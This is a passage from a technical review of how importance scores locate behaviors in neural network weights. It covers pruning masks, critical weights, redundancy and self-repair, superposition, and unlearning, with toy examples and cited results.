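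Each method produces a mask, the pattern of kept and deleted weights. Su and colleagues shuffled the mask within each layer, which changed which weights were kept but not how many. They then trained the shuffled networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and accuracy did not drop. It also did not drop when they computed the masks on images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained on the real data. The only property of the mask that affected accuracy was the share of weights it kept in each layer.

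They next pruned without scores, using a simple formula to set the share of weights kept in each layer, with smaller shares in deeper layers, and choosing those weights at random. With 98 percent of the weights deleted, a ResNet32 pruned this way reached 89.1 percent accuracy, compared with 87.9 for SNIP, 88.9 for lottery tickets and 89.2 for GraSP.

If a layer keeps 2 percent of its weights, a shuffled mask shares on average only 2 percent of its kept weights with the original. Almost entirely different sets of weights therefore reached the same accuracy, so no particular set was necessary. This is possible because training after pruning can adjust the surviving weights to compute whatever the task requires.

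The result does not carry over to language models pruned in one shot, which get no such training. Kong and colleagues deleted the same share of weights from every layer whichever score they used, so the gap between magnitude and Wanda (150.9 against 8.76 for Llama 3.1 8B) comes entirely from which weights each score kept within a layer. In this setting, the scores do contain information about individual weights, at least about which ones a model can spare.

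One method, learning rate rewinding, passed the checks of Su and colleagues. It trains the full network, deletes the smallest weights and retrains the rest from their learned values, using the original schedule of step sizes. With 98 percent of the weights deleted, ResNet32 reached 90.8 percent accuracy. Shuffling the surviving weights' values within each layer, while leaving the mask alone, lowered this to 88.5 percent, and using half the data for the pruning step lowered it to 90.0 percent. Su and colleagues argue that a method hurt by such mild changes would also fail under the harsher ones. However, both changes damage what the network has learned before retraining starts, so they show that the learned values matter but do not isolate the effect of the score that chose which weights to keep.

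Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, supply cleaner evidence. They blame the failures on scoring weights one at a time, which ignores how weights depend on each other. SNIP aims to change the loss as little as possible, yet at high sparsity its masks could change the loss more than plain magnitude pruning did. Their alternative chooses the whole mask at once:

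1. Train the network briefly, then freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight a probability of being kept, starting from the same value for all.
3. Sample soft masks from these probabilities and adjust the probabilities by gradient descent, so that the masked network's outputs stay close to those of the full network and the expected number of kept weights approaches the target.
4. Keep the weights with the highest probabilities and resume training.

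On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 pruned to 1.44 percent of its weights reached 80.3 percent accuracy with this method and 67.7 percent with SNIP. Shuffling the mask within layers lowered the accuracy, and so did keeping the least probable weights instead. The competing methods keep similar shares of the weights in each layer, so the advantage probably comes from which individual weights are kept.

The tests cover only image classification, and they show that a jointly chosen set of weights can be unusually good to keep. The test that comes closest to a removal inverts the choice and takes away the preferred weights. But the network is then trained, and the test measures overall accuracy rather than the loss of one behavior.

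### Weights that every behavior needs

Deleting the weights at the very top of a ranking can drastically reduce a model's accuracy. Datta and colleagues ranked the weights of three language models by their Weight-Adjusted Gradients score (the signed product of weight and gradient) and set the most extreme ones to zero. In LLaMA3.2-3B, zeroing about 1,500 weights, or 0.5 per million, brought accuracy close to zero on most of the programming, math and common-sense tests. In the other two models, they zeroed up to 2 per million. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by gradient alone or by magnitude alone did much less damage.

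So these weights are necessary for solving math problems, but the way the models failed suggests that the weights are not specific to math. Given a problem about how Greg and his three siblings should split 20 dollars, Qwen3-4B with 8,000 weights zeroed repeated the name "Greg" endlessly. On programming tasks, it repeated the description of the function and never wrote the function. A model in this state can't write coherent text, so it fails at every task that requires it.

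Datta and colleagues tested each set of weights only on the task used to score it, so they did not measure how zeroing the "math" weights affects programming. They found that most of the selected weights lie in the last layers, whatever the task, but that the average size of the score is highest in the early and middle layers. Which layers appear most important therefore depends on whether one selects individual weights or averages the scores within each layer.

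Other work finds critical neurons that do not depend on the input. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, added noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and silenced them in that order, starting with the most changed, until the model broke down. Across 21 models this often took fewer than ten neurons, and any text longer than ten tokens identified the same ones. In one 70-billion-weight model, the probability of "Paris" as the capital of France was 0.74 with one critical neuron silenced, 0.46 with two and 0.000005 with three, a final drop that adding up the neurons' separate effects would not have predicted.

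Single weights can be just as critical. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) studied "super weights", which produce extremely large activations. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights did so on all 1,000 texts they tested. Zeroing the super weights that earlier researchers had identified in OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.6 to 42,024. Zeroing weights chosen by magnitude in five other models had no measurable effect, so large magnitude alone does not make a weight critical.

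Weights that every behavior depends on rank high for any one behavior. Suppose deleting weight U raises the loss by 9 on anything the model writes, while deleting V raises it by 2 on the phone number and by 0.01 elsewhere. Ranking weights by their effect on the phone number puts U above V. If there are a thousand weights like U, the top thousand might include none that are specific to the phone number.

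Large activations add to the problem, because a larger input to a weight raises its Wanda score and, other things being equal, its gradient, whatever behavior is being scored. Comparing the scores with those on other data can filter out weights that score high for this reason.

However, not all high-scoring components are shared across tasks. *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (2026) reports neurons and weights that are active across 15 tasks, but *Weight Patching* (2026) compared the top-ranked heads and neurons for six instruction-following tasks and found that a negligible fraction were common to all or most of them. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 46 tasks and six models of 24 to 123 billion weights, the components selected for two tasks overlapped 3.5 to 5.9 times as much when both tasks came from the same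 domain, such as language or physics, as when they did not. Ablation gave the same pattern. A high score may therefore reflect machinery that is general, specific to a domain, or narrower still, and only tests on other behaviors can distinguish these cases.

A critical weight is not necessarily a good one to change. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest weights of OLMo-1B, between 100 and 8,192 of them, on a set of science questions. Accuracy fell from 60.7 percent to about 25 percent, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer instead raised accuracy to 64.2 percent.

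The applications Datta and colleagues tried show a similar split between protecting weights and changing them. When they stored most of LLaMA3.2-3B at low precision and kept only the top-scoring groups of weights at full precision, the model solved 35.2 percent of programming tasks, against 29.2 percent with randomly chosen groups. On Gemma3-12B the gain was only about one point. For unlearning, they applied a standard method only to the top-ranked 75 percent of layers. This improved forgetting somewhat, and mostly improved general performance, compared with updating the whole model. But they did not compare it with a random choice of layers, and selecting layers with either the highest or the lowest signed scores helped, so part of the benefit may come from updating fewer layers.

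## Redundancy: behaviors that survive the removal of any one part

Redundant weights tend to rank too low, although weights that every behavior needs can rank too high. Even a weight that carries a complete copy of a behavior can score zero.

### Two weights, either of which is enough

Suppose a network outputs min(1, w₁ + w₂). Both weights are 1, the target is 1 and the loss is the squared error.

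| Deleted | w₁ + w₂ | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| w₁ only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| w₂ only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ablating either weight alone doesn't change the output, so both get an ablation score of zero. Their gradients are also zero, because a small change in either weight leaves the sum above 1 and the output at 1. SNIP multiplies the gradient by the weight and Fisher scores square the gradient, so these scores are zero too. The full Hessian is also zero, so Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon don't help. Magnitude gives each weight a score of 1, but that score doesn't depend on the behavior.

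If one deletes w₁ and then scores w₂ again, ablation correctly gives a loss increase of 1. The gradient is still zero because the loss is at its minimum.

This example depends on the output having a ceiling. For a smooth loss, the second-order expansion for deleting two weights is

ΔL ≈ −θ₁g₁ − θ₂g₂ + ½H₁₁θ₁² + ½H₂₂θ₂² + H₁₂θ₁θ₂

Adding up diagonal scores leaves out the cross term. Suppose the ceiling is removed, the target is 2 and the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². Deleting either weight now raises the loss by 1, but deleting both raises it by 4. The diagonal scores add up to 2, and the cross term supplies the other 2. The cross term can also be negative. If the output is w₁ − w₂ and the target is 0, deleting either weight raises the loss by 1, but deleting both leaves it unchanged. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) warns that pruning by a first-order ranking risks both errors,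 and that deleting only a few weights does not guarantee that the neglected terms are small.

At a minimum of the loss, the cross term for two weights can be no larger than the sum of their two curvature terms. By this estimate, deleting both weights raises the loss by at most twice the sum of their separate scores. For n weights the limit is n times the sum, so deleting a thousand weights with tiny scores can raise the loss a great deal. In the example with a ceiling, the increase exceeds any such limit because the loss is flat near the trained weights and rises only farther away, where the slope and curvature at the trained weights don't predict it.

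Attention heads can produce almost the same situation. A head gives each position a raw score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give the example of shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for positions that hold the values 1, 1 and 0. If one removes the first position's score, softmax moves its share to the second position and the output stays at 1. Only removing both scores changes the output. Write s_j for the share of position j, and G_j for how strongly the model's output reacts to that share. The gradient for the raw score of position j is then

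s_j · Σ_k s_k (G_j − G_k)

When the positions that receive most of the attention carry the same information, their values of G are equal and the gradient nearly vanishes. Gradient scores therefore underrate the weights that direct a head's attention to duplicated information.

### Self-repair in language models

Language models often compensate for removed parts, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied it in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that each called for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They removed one layer at a time by resample ablation, which replaces the layer's output with its output for a different prompt.

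One study compared two measures of each layer's importance, both based on the logit of the model's top answer (the raw score from which the model computes a token's probability). The direct effect is the amount the layer itself adds to that logit. The total effect is how far the logit falls when the layer is ablated. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of an input they may need.

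When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer, later layers changed in two ways. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 add more to the right answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLP layers normally erase part of what attention layers write by lowering the logit of the leading answer, and they lowered it less after the removal. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the repair came from the MLP layers.

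This model learned backups even though DeepMind trained it without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. So dropout, which others had suggested as the reason models learn backups, can't be the cause here.

Removing a whole layer is a large change, and factual prompts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single attention heads on up to a million tokens of ordinary text from the models' training data. They also used resample ablation. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3.

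They found such repair in several model families, mostly for heads in later layers. On average it was partial, but it varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so that the model did better without the head. It also had more than one source:

- Before producing its output, a transformer rescales each token's list of numbers to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the list smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. This restored roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough guide.
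- A few MLP neurons that had been erasing the head's contribution erased less of it. In Llama-7B, the single most helpful neuron made up for at least a tenth of one head's effect on over 40 percent of the tokens where that head mattered most. Different neurons did this on different prompts.

Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair damages localization less than one might expect, because a few parts matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out when their scores are half what they should be. This is more reassuring for a researcher who wants to explain a behavior than for a developer who has to remove all of it.

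Newer measurements suggest that repair weakens as models grow. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested six Pythia models on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They removed attention heads that retrieve the right name until its direct support had fallen by 0.5 logits. The model with 410 million weights recovered slightly more than this, while the one with 12 billion still lost 0.38. The small model has heads that strongly suppress the leading name, and they suppress it less when the name loses support. The large model has little of this suppression, so reducing it recovers less.

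However, the 12-billion-parameter model still has backups. When Gupta and colleagues ablated retrieval heads and held the responding heads at their normal output, the loss grew by another 0.30 logits. One head accounted for 90 percent of the positive response in the 1-billion-parameter model, but it took 34 heads to do so in the 12-billion-parameter model. A score from single ablation may therefore be more accurate in a larger model, while the backups are harder to remove because there are more of them. This evidence comes from one simple task, and the largest model tested is small by current standards. The 70 percent repair in the Chinchilla model also shows that size is not the only factor.

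### Three kinds of backup

A part that compensates for a missing one may have been active all along, may become active only after the removal, or may not exist until further training builds it.

Both weights in the first example are active all along. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found a similar case in small transformers that had learned to sort numbers. Removing one of a set of early components lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, but removing the whole set lowered it by 43.8. Part of that gap comes from removing more components. Unlike the weights in the first example, these components had large gradients. Ye concludes that gradients overrate them, which is true for removing a single component, but gradients were the better guide for removing the whole behavior. Whether gradients reveal active copies thus depends on whether the output has reached a ceiling.

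A backup that becomes active only after the removal is harder to find. Suppose the output is u + b · max(0, 1 − u), with u and b both equal to 1. While u is in place, the second term is zero whatever the value of b, so changing or deleting b has no effect. Once u is removed (set to zero), the output equals b. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a dormant backup and an irrelevant part can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model. No score based only on these quantities can then tell the two apart.

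Their main example from a real model is GPT-2 small, on the same kind of sentence about Mary and John. Removing three heads that copy the right name to the output reduces that name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Eight backup heads, identified in earlier research, then roughly triple their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

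The figure of 0.57 shows that these backups were already partly active. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and question whether ablation activates backups at all. In four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, they identified one or two neurons that carry over half of the model's judgment on whether a statement is true, then gradually reduced the signal in these neurons. If a backup switched on in response, its contribution should stay flat and then rise abruptly. Instead, the contributions of 68 of 81 later neurons and similar components changed roughly linearly with the signal. In 52 of these, the contribution rose as the signal fell. These components were already opposing the signal, and their opposition weakened as the signal did, which looks like a response to damage.

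This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these models, but it covers a single task and components chosen because they promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". When the goal is to remove a behavior, deleting a second copy helps, but deleting a part that was suppressing the behavior may strengthen it. A large response to an ablation does not distinguish these cases, so one has to test the part's effect both before and after the first removal.

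Later training can also create a new mechanism for a behavior, for example when fine-tuning restores one that a developer has removed. No score computed on the current model can identify that mechanism, because it does not exist yet.

| Method | Copy active all along | Backup that becomes active after a removal | Route built by later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SNIP or Fisher | Sometimes | No, if fully dormant | No |
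| Ablating one part | Often misses it | No, if fully dormant | No |
| Ablating a group | Yes, if the group contains every copy | Yes, if the group also contains the first part | No |
| Ablating again after a removal | Yes, once a single copy is left | Yes | Only if repeated after the training |

Some behaviors lack a strong backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the connections that four models use to tell living things from objects, then ran the same search on what remained. The second search found almost nothing that could replace them. The search looked for compact replacements, so it could have missed one spread thinly over many connections.

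### Scoring parts together

The direct remedy is to ablate several parts together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The 1.5-billion-weight model in Mishra's study has 56,280 pairs of heads and about 31 billion pairs of MLP neurons. Testing pairs would still miss a behavior with three copies, because one copy would always remain.

Scoring whole groups takes fewer runs, but it reveals redundancy only if one group contains all the copies. Even an entire attention layer can be too small, since other layers compensated when McGrath and colleagues removed one. Larger groups are more likely to contain every copy, but also more likely to include weights that other behaviors depend on.

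Another option is to estimate the interactions. *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon* chooses the whole set of weights to prune by their joint effect in the second-order expansion. It uses a heuristic search because an exact one would take too long. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) prunes models whose layers contain many alternative MLPs, called experts, and use only a few for each token. It adds a term for each pair of experts in the same layer, and these terms largely determine which experts it keeps. It does not cover pairs in different layers, although much of the self-repair in language models happens across layers. A second-order estimate also fails if the Hessian is zero, as in the two-weight example.

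Edin and colleagues instead alter the gradient. On the backward pass, they make the attention shares more even, so positions with different information also count and the gradient no longer cancels. This approximates the effect of removing several attention scores at once, without a separate run for each part. The method handles duplicates within one head's attention but doesn't address a second head that does the same job.

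Restoring parts instead of removing them can also reveal active copies. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) start from a run on an altered input that gives a different answer, then restore the original activations one part at a time. If either of two copies is enough, restoring either one brings back the original answer, so both score high. Restoration misses parts that work only in combination, which ordinary ablation finds, so Chen and colleagues use both. In GPT-2 small, removing the connections selected this way damaged three tasks more than removing the same number selected by ablation alone. Adding restoration takes roughly one more set of runs. It can't reveal a fully dormant backup, which has no useful activation in the original run to restore.

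Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a part's effect over many orders of removal. In the two-weight example, removing the second weight causes the whole loss, whichever weight that is, so each scores ½, including the dormant backup b. With n copies, each scores 1/n, so the parts behind a behavior with many copies can again be hard to distinguish from other low-scoring parts. Computing exact values requires testing every possible subset of parts. Guan, Liang and He (2023), in *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing*, estimated them from about 40 random orders and stopped each one when the model's performance collapsed. Without early stopping, 40 orders of all the MLP neurons in Mishra's model would take ten million runs.

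On an image classifier, Guan and colleagues' Shapley-value method lowered the average success rate of seven backdoor attacks from 88 to about 2 percent, and accuracy fell by about 3 points. An older method that prunes by activation left the success rate at 66 percent. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of Shapley values, because Guan and colleagues also used images that contained the trigger, while the older method used only clean images.

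Learned masks, like the one Arora and Teuscher used for pruning, select all the parts at once, and the selection depends on the objective. Chen and colleagues show that a search for the smallest set that preserves a behavior tends to keep one of two redundant copies and discard the other, and which one it keeps can depend on the starting values. For removal, the mask should instead find a small set whose deletion stops the behavior, since that set must include every copy that can produce the behavior on its own. This takes a separate optimization for each behavior, and if the copies are fully redundant, a mask that starts with every part in place may get no gradient.

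Scoring the remaining parts again after a removal is the most practical way to find dormant backups. Gong and colleagues measure each candidate's ablation effect before and after they remove a known set of parts, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. For the 141 remaining heads of GPT-2 small, this takes 284 evaluations. A documented backup ranked above another head 94 percent of the time, against 67 percent for the best score from the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the 94 percent fell to 40 percent, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage.

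Elsewhere the signal was much weaker. Across four kinds of mechanism, the average rank correlation between the score and the amount of repair a head performed was only 0.12. The method also works only if the right set is removed first, and if a behavior has three full copies, that set must contain two of them.

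## Superposition and shared weights: removals that damage other behaviors

Even if a behavior has no backups and a score ranks its weights correctly, removing those weights can damage other behaviors. A score computed on the forget set indicates how much the behavior depends on a weight, but not what else depends on that weight. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* describes this as the difference between importance to the forget set and specificity to it.

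A high-scoring weight can be the wrong one to remove for two reasons. The behavior may lie along a direction that cuts across several weights or neurons, which makes whole weights or neurons the wrong unit to remove. Or the network may store so many features in so little space that removing any one of them affects others. Two small examples distinguish these causes.

### Two features in two neurons

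Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features as the directions u = (1, 1)/√2 and v = (1, −1)/√2. If the features have strengths a and b, the activations are

h = a·u + b·v = ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2)

Later layers read a feature by taking the dot product of h with the feature's direction. The two directions, u and v, are at right angles, so h·u = a and h·v = b, and neither feature changes the value read for the other.

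When only u is active, both neurons have an activation of a/√2. When only v is active, their activations are b/√2 and −b/√2. Scores based on the size of activations or gradients therefore can't distinguish the neurons for either u or v.

| | Reading of u | Reading of v |
|---|---|---|
| Intact layer | a | b |
| Setting the second neuron to zero | (a + b)/2 | (a + b)/2 |
| Projecting out u | 0 | b |

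Zeroing one neuron makes each feature's reading half its own signal plus half the other feature's. The two readings are then identical, so later layers cannot tell u from v. Zeroing both neurons removes both features.

Projecting out u subtracts all of the part of h that lies along u and leaves b·v unchanged. A developer can build the projection into the weights. If a neuron in the next layer multiplies the two activations by weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the new weights are 0.3 and −0.3, which are half the original difference with opposite signs. Deleting one or both of the original weights could not produce this pair.

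Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use the same arrangement to show that neurons can respond to several features without superposition. The layer has room for both features, and rotating their directions by 45 degrees would give each feature its own neuron, so the damage comes entirely from removing a neuron instead of a direction.

### Three features in two neurons

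Now suppose the two neurons represent three features, whose directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ have length 1 and lie at 120 degrees to one another. The dot product of any two directions is −½, so when one feature is active, the other two get a reading of −½ times its strength. If later layers replace negative readings with zero, they still recover the active feature exactly, provided only one is active.

Projecting out w₁ turns w₂ into w₂ + ½w₁. When the second feature has strength 1, its reading falls from 1 to 1 − (−½)² = ¾. The third feature also loses a quarter of its signal. In general, projecting out one direction removes a fraction of another feature's signal equal to the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions.

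Choosing a better unit doesn't help here. If w₁ lies exactly along one neuron, deleting that neuron is the same operation as projecting out w₁, and it loses the same quarter. The damage comes from the crowding itself, rather than from the choice of unit that caused the failure in the first example.

Later layers could make up for the lost quarter by multiplying the readings by 4/3. However, the projection leaves only one dimension, in which the second and third features point in opposite directions. If both are equally active, they cancel, and no later layer can recover them. Before the removal, the features cancelled completely only when all three were equally active.

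When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable. For d features with directions of length 1 in m dimensions, where d is larger than m, Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of d(d − m)/m on the sum of the squared cosines over all ordered pairs. Dividing by d shows that projecting out one feature removes, on average over the choice of feature, a total of at least (d − m)/m times one full signal from the others. For three features in two dimensions this is ½, as in the example, where the other two features lose a quarter each. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions it is nine full signals, but if that loss were spread evenly over the other 9,999 features, each would lose less than 0.1 percent. In a wide layer, the greater danger is therefore to features that overlap with the removed one much more than average.

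Cai, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, prove a related bound for removing whole classes from a classifier by applying one fixed linear map to the activations of the last hidden layer. If the map makes the forgotten classes indistinguishable to any linear classifier, it must disturb the retained classes' scores by at least a sum of squared cosines between the directions that separate the forgotten classes from one another and the directions that affect the retained classes' scores. Each term also depends on how strongly the latter direction affects those scores. The bound is zero only if the two sets of directions are perpendicular.

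The theorem makes simplifying assumptions about how activations vary, but its predictions closely matched the measured damage in image and speaker classifiers, with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00. Projecting out random subspaces of the same size did far less damage, so the damage came from the overlap, not the number of directions removed.

The bound doesn't apply if the projection depends on the input. Cai and colleagues project mainly when the classifier's scores favor a forgotten class. After they removed ten speakers this way, a new classifier trained on the resulting activations recognized the retained speakers 92.4 percent of the time, compared with 80.9 percent when the projection applied to every input. Neither classifier recovered any of the forgotten speakers. But the layers that compute the activations keep their original weights, so anyone who has those weights can skip the projection.

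### How well the superposition account holds in real models

The superposition account comes from Elhage and colleagues. In one of their experiments, a small network compressed five features of differing importance into two dimensions and reconstructed them. When the features were usually active, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

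A simple case from Shi and colleagues shows why rarity matters. Two features, each either on or off, share one dimension as opposite directions. Each is on with probability p, independently of the other. The network makes an error only when both are on, which happens with probability p², and its expected squared error is 2p². If the network instead stores one feature and always treats the other as off, its expected squared error is p. When p is 0.01, sharing gives an error of 0.0002 and dropping a feature gives an error of 0.01.

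Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over from these small networks to real ones. Later evidence is suggestive but indirect:

- Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as sums of a few directions from a long list. *Representational Capacity* (2026) counts their success as direct evidence of superposition, since they find more interpretable directions than the layer has dimensions. However, the researcher chooses the length of the list. Shi and colleagues describe artificial data with two true features on which a random list of 1,000 directions satisfies the training objective better than the best list of two.
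- *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that the loss of language models falls with width as a toy model with strong superposition predicts. Shi and colleagues point out that this analysis treats each token as a feature and measures only the output layer.
- In early layers of the Pythia language models, single neurons respond to a compound word and also to unrelated word sequences, while the sum of three neurons picks out the compound almost perfectly. Shi and colleagues note that this fits superposition without demonstrating more features than neurons.

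Barez and colleagues still list superposition as one of the field's hypotheses. The triangles and pentagons are results from toy models, and nobody has measured how much of the mixing in real neurons comes from crowding. Pruning can do damage even without crowding, as in the first two-neuron example.

Evidence from language models on which unit to remove is mixed. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Marks and others on classifiers that had learned to guess a person's profession from gender. The researchers tried to remove the gender cue and measured accuracy on the group for which the classifier did worst. In Pythia-70M, zeroing directions from sparse autoencoders raised this accuracy from 24.4 to 62.9 percent, while ablating neurons raised it to 41.5 percent. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing directions raised accuracy from 18.2 to 56.7 percent, while ablating neurons lowered it to 5.6 percent.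 Some of the difference may come from the method of removal, because the researchers set the directions to zero but replaced the neurons with their averages.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced behaviors through MLP neurons as successfully as through the same number of sparse-autoencoder directions. This makes neurons a reasonable unit for explaining a behavior, but it doesn't show that deleting them leaves other behaviors intact.

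Features may also overlap because the overlap encodes how they are related. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) offers evidence that models place related features at small angles for this purpose. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) warns that changing one such feature can affect others, and that forcing the directions apart may distort the concepts. If overlap does encode these relationships, a wider network would not make the features independent, and removing one would be most likely to damage the features closely related to it.

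When two layers both hold overlapping features, some of the effective connections between those features are by-products of the overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, define a real connection as one whose deletion raises the loss noticeably. In their more realistic toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, some by-products were as large as some real connections, so magnitude alone could not separate them. Scores that take little compute, including a connection's average effect, looked more promising for finding the connections that most affect the loss than for finding every real one. Olah and colleagues call the work very preliminary.

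### Six models with different amounts of sharing

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied how much two bodies of knowledge overlap in a model during training, because nobody can adjust this overlap in an ordinary model. They trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on the same English Wikipedia text, about 3.7 percent of which came from biology articles. They applied Selective Gradient Masking, which steers what a model learns from chosen articles into a small set of weights, for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of each model's training steps.

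On three measures of distance, the models' representations of biology and of other text moved further apart as this share increased. The largest change came between 40 and 60 percent.

Wybitul and colleagues then tried to remove biology from every model with three unlearning methods, none of which used any information about how the models had been trained:

- Weighted Gradient Ascent raises the loss on biology text, concentrating on tokens the model predicts confidently, and lowers the loss on the retained text.
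- Weight Divergence Regularization trains on the retained text while moving the weights away from their original values.
- Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes a middle layer's activations toward random directions on biology text and keeps them near their original values on the retained text.

They ran four to six settings of each method, with five random seeds per setting. They also measured damage to performance on related articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment, which the unlearning methods never trained on. The table compares the models when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. It gives the rise in loss on the other text for the most separated models, relative to the model trained without masking.

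| Method | Cost on retained text | Cost on related text |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted Gradient Ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight Divergence Regularization | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping errors | Lower, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear order |

Under RMU, the model with only 20 percent masking did about as well as the most separated ones, which breaks the trend. RMU also did about a hundred times less damage than Weight Divergence Regularization, so the fourfold difference under RMU is small in absolute terms.

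The data and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models, so neither explains the differences. This is the best evidence so far that sharing weights makes removal more damaging to other behaviors. But Wybitul and colleagues caution that the altered training may have changed more than entanglement. Localization is an obvious candidate, since the masking also concentrates biology knowledge in a few weights. None of the three methods selects weights by an importance score, so the experiment doesn't test whether a score can find the weights that are least shared.

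Sharing can also make removal easier when the facts that share weights are all in the forget set. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) measured how strongly facts in language models are connected. Before unlearning, more connected facts were recalled better, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51 on average. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the correlation was negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, averaging −0.14 to −0.25. The proposed explanation is that the update for each fact also disturbs the weights it shares with the others. The negative correlations are weak and do not isolate the cause.

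### What subtracting retain-set scores can repair

Subtracting a weight's importance score on the retained data from its score on the forget set helps when the two sets depend on different weights, or on the same weights to different degrees.

*Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* tested this on an image classifier that had to forget 5,000 of its 40,000 training images. The method resets the selected neurons, which contain up to 30 percent of the weights, and retrains only those neurons on the retained images. For each forgotten image, the researchers measured the damage to the most similar retained image of the same class. Across eleven settings, taking retain-set scores into account consistently caused less damage to these images than using forget-set scores alone. Average accuracy over all 35,000 retained images can easily hide such damage.

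Subtracting scores can't separate two features that use the same weights equally. In the first two-neuron example, if u and v are equally strong, their scores are equal on each neuron, so the difference is zero and the ratio is one for both neurons. A cutoff on either measure can then select only both neurons or neither.

Real networks can come close to this situation. Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026), in *Learning with Unlearning*, computed Fisher scores on the data to delete and the data to keep. They called a weight contested if it was important but neither score clearly dominated. The number of contested weights depends on the chosen cutoffs, but they argue that knowledge to keep and knowledge to delete often share the same weights. In OLMo-1B, *SIMU* (2025) found 1,768 neurons that were critical only to the forget set and 14,968 that were critical to both the forget and retain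 sets, on a benchmark where the two sets are very similar. Unlearning may work less well if it skips the shared neurons, because they carry much of the knowledge to be deleted. The same dilemma arises when weights serve both safety and general usefulness.

For contested weights, Vahedifar and colleagues change the direction of the update instead of choosing between weights. They take the gradient of the loss on the data to forget, g_f, and remove the part that lies along the gradient on the retained data, g_r:

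g = g_f − (g_f·g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

Suppose two weights have forget-set gradients of 3 and 1 and retain-set gradients of 1 and 1. Subtracting the retain-set magnitudes from the forget-set magnitudes gives 2 and 0, which selects the first weight, but increasing it also raises the retain-set loss. Removing the forget-set gradient's component along the retain-set gradient gives g = (3, 1) − 2·(1, 1) = (1, −1). A small step in this direction increases the first weight and decreases the second by the same amount, which raises the forget-set loss while the two effects on the retain-set loss cancel.

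This cancellation holds only for small steps and for the retained examples used to compute g_r. Pruning moves a weight all the way to zero, so the cancellation is not guaranteed there.

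## Editing facts: where a fact is found and where it can be changed

The main approach to model editing first tries to locate where a model stores a fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in, and then changes the fact there. Editing is an unusually direct test of localization, because researchers can make the same edit in many places and check whether it works best in the place the localization method identified.

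### MLP layers as key-value memories

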